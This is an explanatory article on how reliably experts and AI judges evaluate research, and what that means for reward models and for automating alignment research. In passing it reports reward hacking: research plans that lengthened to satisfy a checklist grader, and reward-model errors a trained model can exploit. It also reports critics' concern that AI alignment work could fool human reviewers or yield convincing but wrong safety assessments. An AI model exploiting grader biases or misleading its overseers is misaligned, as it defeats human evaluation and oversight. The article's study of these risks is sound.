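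Yang and Wang also cite an earlier study of AI reviewers that write full reviews. The reviewers' scores for original papers correlated at 0.80, but the gains they gave to revised versions correlated at only 0.09 to 0.42. This is compatible with Baumann and colleagues' finding that rewriting raises scores from several models. General polish may raise every model's scores a little, even if the models' scores differ on which papers or paragraphs improved most.

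Two AI reviewers can therefore agree well on a fixed set of papers and still reward different changes to them. Someone who uses one reviewer to choose revisions or to train another AI needs to know how it responds to the resulting changes, and they can't learn this from its agreement on existing papers.

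## What the measured agreement implies for training and judging AI research

Developers want AI systems that can propose research, choose between projects and write papers. To train or test such systems, they need to know which research is good, and often they can only ask experts. Disagreement between experts therefore limits how much a system can learn from their opinions and how well developers can use those opinions to judge its work.

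### From review scores to pairwise comparisons

Training a model on human opinion usually starts with people comparing two outputs, such as two answers to the same question, and picking the better one. Developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, which gives each output a numerical score, so that the preferred output in each pair tends to score higher. The original model then produces many new outputs, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the original model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this method with training on mathematics and code, where a proof checker or a test can supply the reward.

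The normal model of review scores also predicts how often reviewers would agree in such comparisons. If single-reviewer reliability is r, two reviewers who read the same two papers prefer the same one with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where the arcsine is in radians. Replacing r with √r gives the probability that one reviewer prefers the same paper as the long-run consensus, meaning the average opinion of a very large number of reviewers. At the NeurIPS 2021 reliability of about 0.26, the two probabilities are 58% and 67%. Coin tosses would give 50%.

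The calculation assumes that the two papers are a random pair from all submissions, that scores follow a normal distribution without ties, and that reviewers make independent errors. It also assumes that comparing two papers side by side is as noisy as scoring them separately. Tong and colleagues consider comparison more reliable, and if they are right, the percentages are too low. A reviewer's leniency doesn't affect the result, because the same person judges both papers.

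| Who judges | Reliability | Two such judges agree | One matches the consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ICLR 2027 reviewer, first round | 0.19 | 56% | 64% |
| One NeurIPS 2021 reviewer | 0.26 | 58% | 67% |
| One NIH reviewer | 0.34 | 61% | 70% |
| A NeurIPS 2021 committee | 0.59 | 70% | 78% |
| One labeller for InstructGPT | 0.66 (implied) | 73% | 80% |

The last row shows ordinary AI feedback. OpenAI reported in 2022 that the people who compared answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. By this measure, one labeller was slightly more consistent than a conference committee. Much of the difference may be due to the material they judged, since one of two answers to an everyday question is often plainly worse.

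### What noisy labels cost

Suppose that, with perfect labels, papers with some feature would win 60% of their comparisons, a lead of 20 percentage points over the papers without it. If a third of the labels are flipped at random, the feature wins only 53.3% of the time, and its lead shrinks to 6.7 points. Random error in an average falls with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a lead a third as large takes about nine times as many. In general, if a share *e* of labels is wrong, the number needed grows by a factor of about

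1/(1 − 2e)²

A single NeurIPS reviewer contradicts the consensus on about 33% of random pairs, which makes the factor close to nine. An InstructGPT labeller contradicts it on about 20%, which makes the factor 2.8.

To match 10,000 perfect comparisons of papers, a developer would need about 90,000 real ones. If each comparison involved two new papers and each paper took three hours to read, the reading would take about 270 years of working time. This estimate is rough because reviewers make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. If one paper were one standard deviation above average and the other one standard deviation below, a reviewer would order them correctly about 80% of the time. On near-ties, where a mistake matters less, the reviewer would do little better than chance.

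If there are enough papers, a developer training a reward model should also use one reviewer per pair and label more pairs, rather than have several people review the same papers. With four reviewers per pair, the error rate falls to about 22% and 3.3 labels can replace one perfect label, but those labels take about 13 individual judgments. With single reviewers, about nine judgments are enough. A conference has to get each decision right, while a reward model can learn from many unreliable labels on different papers.

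### Errors that more labels cannot remove

More labels reduce only the errors that reviewers make independently. Suppose again that reviewers' shared opinion has a correlation of 0.7 with the quality a developer wants. One reviewer would then pick the truly better paper 62% of the time. A reward model trained on unlimited labels would reach no more than 75%, because it would also learn the mistakes that reviewers share.

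Training can amplify errors that reviewers make consistently. If one reviewer overrates a paper on a bad day, a model cannot learn to cause that mistake again. But if reviewers reliably overrate confident prose, training rewards it every time, and the model will produce more of it. A fixed reward model also has consistent errors. If it is trained on too few labels, it partly learns their noise, which turns random disagreement between people into consistent errors that the model being trained can exploit.

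*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) describes training a language model to write research plans, with a copy of the original model grading each plan against a checklist drawn from a published paper. In early experiments, the plans became much longer. A longer plan is more likely to cover every item on the checklist, and AI graders also tend to favour length for its own sake. Goel and colleagues responded by penalising any plan over a strict length limit. Developers can correct a bias this way if they have noticed it and can measure it, which is harder when the bias concerns which questions count as important.

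AI graders also share less obvious errors. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that, compared with expert reviews, AI-written reviews focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested six leading AI systems on open research questions and found that all of them often made the questions sound partly answered. On 40 questions from newly accepted papers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% to be unstudied when asked directly, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Averaging ordinary answers from all six systems would preserve this error. Zyskind largely corrected it by building each answer from the system's direct judgment and separate checks of the cited papers, which raised Astra's 8% to 95%.

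### Experts judge AI ideas before and after the work

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas from 49 researchers in natural language processing, who wrote one each, with ideas from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Seventy-nine experts reviewed the ideas without knowing who or what had written them. On a ten-point scale, the AI's ideas scored 5.64 for novelty and the researchers' ideas scored 4.84. Overall scores hardly differed, at 4.85 for the AI's ideas and 4.68 for the researchers'.

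Si, Yang and Hashimoto measured agreement by randomly splitting each idea's reviewers into two halves. They used one half to pick the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, then checked how often the other half agreed. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The researchers compare this with 66.0% for the NeurIPS 2021 committees and 71.9% for ICLR 2024. The NeurIPS figure covers all papers, including borderline ones, while the test on ideas used only the extremes, which should have made agreement easier. With at most about 70 ideas in the two extreme groups, the 56.1% could easily be due to chance.

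The study could still detect a difference in novelty because the errors in individual reviews mostly cancelled out over many ideas. A tendency to overrate one kind of idea would not cancel out, and a follow-up experiment suggests the reviewers had such a tendency.

For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one of the ideas. Nineteen researchers got an idea from a person and 24 got one from the AI. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their ideas and wrote short papers about them. Fifty-eight experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

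| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. They ended up lower, though the final difference was not statistically significant when each idea counted once. Reviewers who saw only the ideas had often assumed that the method would work, and rarely asked about missing comparisons or computing costs. They had also been impressed by overly ambitious plans in some AI ideas. For six AI ideas, the researchers replaced a proposed human-participant study with an automatic test, but excluding those six did not change the result.

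The scores before and after the work had almost no correlation, −0.09 for the AI's overall scores and 0.16 for the human ones. An idea's quality could still affect the outcome, because with so few projects a true correlation of 0.4 could produce either figure. Noise in both sets of reviews would also make the measured correlation much weaker than the real one. Even if the idea completely determined the outcome, the correlation could not have been much above 0.35, assuming that the 56.1% agreement reflects the reliability of the first reviews and that the second reviews were as reliable as those at NeurIPS.

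The drop in the averages is stronger evidence. The reviewers overrated the AI's ideas as a group, so having more of them read the same proposals would have made the average scores more precise without correcting the overrating. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024 and all the ideas concerned prompting techniques, so the gap may be a different size for current systems or other kinds of research.

### What one accepted paper shows

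Some developers have sent papers written entirely by AI to human reviewers. In 2025, Sakana AI submitted three such papers to an ICLR workshop, and one scored well enough to be accepted. Si and colleagues complain that developers of such systems "occasionally submit cherry-picked examples to peer reviews".

How much an acceptance shows depends on the venue and the number of attempts. The table applies the normal model, with the 2021 committee reliability of 0.586, to a main conference that accepts 22.7% of papers and a workshop that accepts 70%. Quality here means reviewers' shared opinion of a paper relative to the other submissions.

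| Venue | Quality of every AI paper | Chance that one is accepted | Chance that at least one of three is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main conference | Average | 12% | 32% |
| Main conference | One standard deviation below average | 1% | 3% |
| Workshop | Average | 79% | 99% |
| Workshop | One standard deviation below average | 35% | 73% |

An acceptance at the main conference is fairly good evidence that a system can write something better than a poor paper. But a system that wrote only average papers would get at least one accepted about a third of the time if it submitted three, and 73% of the time if it submitted ten. At the workshop, even a system that wrote only poor papers would usually get at least one of three accepted.

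One acceptance in three attempts is compatible with a true acceptance rate from about 1% to 91%. To tell a 12% rate from the conference's usual 22.7%, a developer would need to submit about 70 papers and report every outcome, assuming a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Organisers might reasonably object to so many submissions. Si and colleagues instead paid reviewers to assess a mixture of human and AI papers without telling them which were which. This gives better evidence and doesn't burden volunteers.

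### Models trained to judge research

Expert reviews are expensive, so several teams have trained models on other signals of research quality. Tong and colleagues used citations. They built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and year in which one paper had far more citations, and trained models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. A model had to pick correctly with the papers shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Their best model was right on 82.7% of test pairs, compared with 69.7% before training and 81.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It did equally well on papers published after its training data ended.

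The same model picked the higher-scoring of two ICLR submissions 88.5% of the time. Even a perfect judge of reviewers' shared opinion would match the ranking by average final scores on only about 83% of random ICLR pairs, because those averages depend partly on luck. The test pairs must therefore have been easier than random ones, or the model may have remembered something about the papers. The model is unlikely to do nearly as well on the close decisions that cause most disagreement between committees.

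A model that predicts citations is partly predicting how much attention a paper will get. In one published example, the model chose correctly after comparing how general the two papers' topics were and their "citation momentum". Tong and colleagues checked that training still helped when both papers came from the same researcher or covered similar topics. This makes it less likely that the model relies on the crudest shortcuts, but it is still trained to predict citations, which are only weakly linked to review scores.

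Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge as a reward model to train another model to propose research. Three AI judges preferred this model's ideas after training to its ideas before training 81.5% of the time. But the figure was 73.0% when the rewards came from a model that hadn't been trained on citations, so most of the improvement did not depend on learning from citations. Nobody carried out the ideas, and given the drop that Si and colleagues found, the judges' preference is weak evidence that the ideas would lead to better research.

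Goel and colleagues gave their model's research plans a stronger test by having human experts compare them. Over 225 hours of work, the experts preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of research goals and approved 84% of the checklist items used for grading. This shows that a model trained with checklists taken from papers can learn to write plans that experts like, though nobody carried out these plans either.

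Other teams have trained models on the outcomes of past research to predict which of two ideas worked better on the same benchmarks. In 2025, Wen, Si and colleagues reported in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* that leading models of the time, without special training, did no better than guessing. *Forecasting Research Success Through Learned Comparison of Scientific Ideas* describes small models that, after training on such comparisons from a set of 11,488 pairs, were right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) suggests using such a model to shortlist ideas or as a reward model, but says its experiments do not yet show how well this would work.

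Benchmark outcomes are a better target than opinions for anyone who wants ideas that work, because they don't depend on reviewers' tastes. But benchmark outcomes cover only research that aims to raise a score on an existing test, and the pairs come from results that somebody chose to publish.

### Scoring research choices by their results

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used test scores instead of expert opinion to compare AI models and human experts on eight open-ended machine-learning problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model or expert decided which experiments to run and what to conclude, and the same AI programmer carried out the experiments for everyone. Each attempt had 40 hours on one powerful chip, and the final solution was scored on data that the model or expert had not seen.

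Twenty-four experts took part, at least two per problem, and the best human attempt on each problem served as the standard. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it reached the same score in less than half the computing time. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

Measured results also contain noise, which Jaffe and Sherburn estimated by rerunning 24 of the experiments nine times each with different random starting points. Because of this variation, a perfect forecaster would have an average error of about 0.21 on the scale they used for prediction errors, compared with 0.61 for predicting that each experiment would repeat the previous score. A repeated experiment measures the same thing each time, unlike a second opinion from a reviewer, so averaging the runs brings the result closer to the true score.

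The best human experts measured this variation at the start and later ignored any gain smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1, another strong model, could choose experiments well but rarely repeated one, so it was worse at judging whether an improvement was real.

Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with fast, clear scores. When they hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though four problems were too few to rule out chance. *TasteVal* also gives everyone the problem in advance, so it does not measure whether a model can recognise a problem worth solving. An AI labelled 540 solutions for novelty and found none with a component that was new to the literature. The results are good evidence that AI can direct experiments towards a known goal, but that ability is only part of what reviewers are asked to judge.

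### Safety researchers compare proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had to rely on opinion to judge research that has no clear score. Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. Baig and colleagues measured agreement between people in different pairs, which makes the design a small consistency experiment.

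The researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time before discussion and 49% after. As at NeurIPS and on the grant panels, talking to one colleague did not bring people into closer agreement with colleagues they hadn't talked to. Agreement clearly exceeded chance only when the researchers felt strongly confident after discussion. It was then 68%, but with 65 comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 79%.

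An agreement rate of 53% implies a single-reviewer reliability of only about 0.09. Range restriction probably lowers this reliability, because one AI system wrote all the proposals and Baig and colleagues had already filtered out weaker ones.

The reasons for disagreement were classified from transcripts of the discussions. In 32% of cases, somebody had misread the proposal, found the text confusing or not known about earlier work. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations, for example about whether a technique would work in new situations. In another 21%, they gave different weights to importance, novelty and practicality. More careful reading could prevent many of the disagreements in the first group. Experiments might eventually settle those in the second, but those in the third would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts.

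Baig and colleagues built a test for AI models from 92 pairs of proposals in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers agree with these choices 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most others did no better than chance. With so few pairs, each model's figure is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

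A commenter on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the people had been able to discuss their judgments and the models had not. A reply confirmed this but argued that varying how long a model reasons is the fairer comparison. The filtering also removed most of the pairs on which experts disagree, so a model that reached 77% would have learned to recognise clear cases, but the test would not show whether it could help with the closer choices that researchers face more often.

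### Can people judge alignment research more easily than produce it?

The difficulty of judging proposals matters for a plan to have AI systems do much of the research on *alignment*, the problem of making AI reliably act as people intend. If people can recognise good alignment research that they could not have produced, they can supervise AI systems that work faster or better than they do.

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who previously worked at OpenAI, has long defended this plan. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* argues that evaluation is easier than generation in many domains, including alignment research. His talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* makes the same claim about academic research in general.

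Low agreement between reviewers does not refute Leike's claim, which is about how hard it is to evaluate research relative to doing it. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, carrying out an idea took 103 hours and reviewing the result took 52 minutes, so a hundred reviews would have taken less time than the project. If noise in individual reviews were the only problem, people could collect many reviews and average them.

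Critics object that the remaining error is the dangerous part. In an online discussion of Leike's proposal, one argued that selecting alignment strategies that look promising to human reviewers will also select strategies that fool them. Another participant replied that the size of this problem depends on the field. A mathematician can often check a proof that they could not have found, whereas a broad argument about future AI may be as hard to assess as to write. A practical reply to the critics is that if people cannot recognise good alignment research, they will also struggle to choose between human researchers' proposals.

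The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides the field in a similar way in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025). He expects people to judge experimental alignment work about as well as they judge other sciences, where human evaluation has a decent record. He is more worried about conceptual work that resembles philosophy or forecasting. He proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to improve evaluation methods, such as using AI to help people check AI or detecting whether a system is deceiving its supervisors. If those methods work, people could trust AI with more of the conceptual research.

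A commenter on Carlsmith's essay doubted that this would close the gap with research on making AI more capable. The commenter argued that developers can ultimately check progress in capabilities against objective measures such as revenue, whereas progress in alignment depends on human judgment that may be faulty. Revenue is a crude measure, but it does not depend on reviewers' opinions.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) extend this objection in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. They argue that alignment research includes many tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. AI systems trained on such judgments could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment without intending to deceive, because their work would contain errors that reviewers consistently miss. In Si and colleagues' experiment, experts shared an error of this kind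 on a small scale when they overrated the AI ideas, and carrying out the ideas exposed it. Bowkis and colleagues worry about cases where that check is unavailable because nobody can safely test how a powerful AI system acts in a dangerous situation.

Leike seems to accept part of this. He later wrote on X that most alignment research "is not very crisp and requires research taste when evaluating". He said this was why Anthropic first gave its automated researchers a problem with a measurable result. The problem was how to supervise AI when people can give only weak guidance. Progress on it might later help with less measurable work.

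Anthropic has also tested AI agents on reducing ten kinds of alignment failure, such as deception, and measured their success with safety benchmarks. In the deception experiment, the agents' best method beat ideas from experienced researchers and also worked on a model 4.5 times as large. Reviewers' tastes didn't affect these scores, but somebody still had to decide that the benchmarks represented the failures that matter and that good results would carry over to more dangerous systems.
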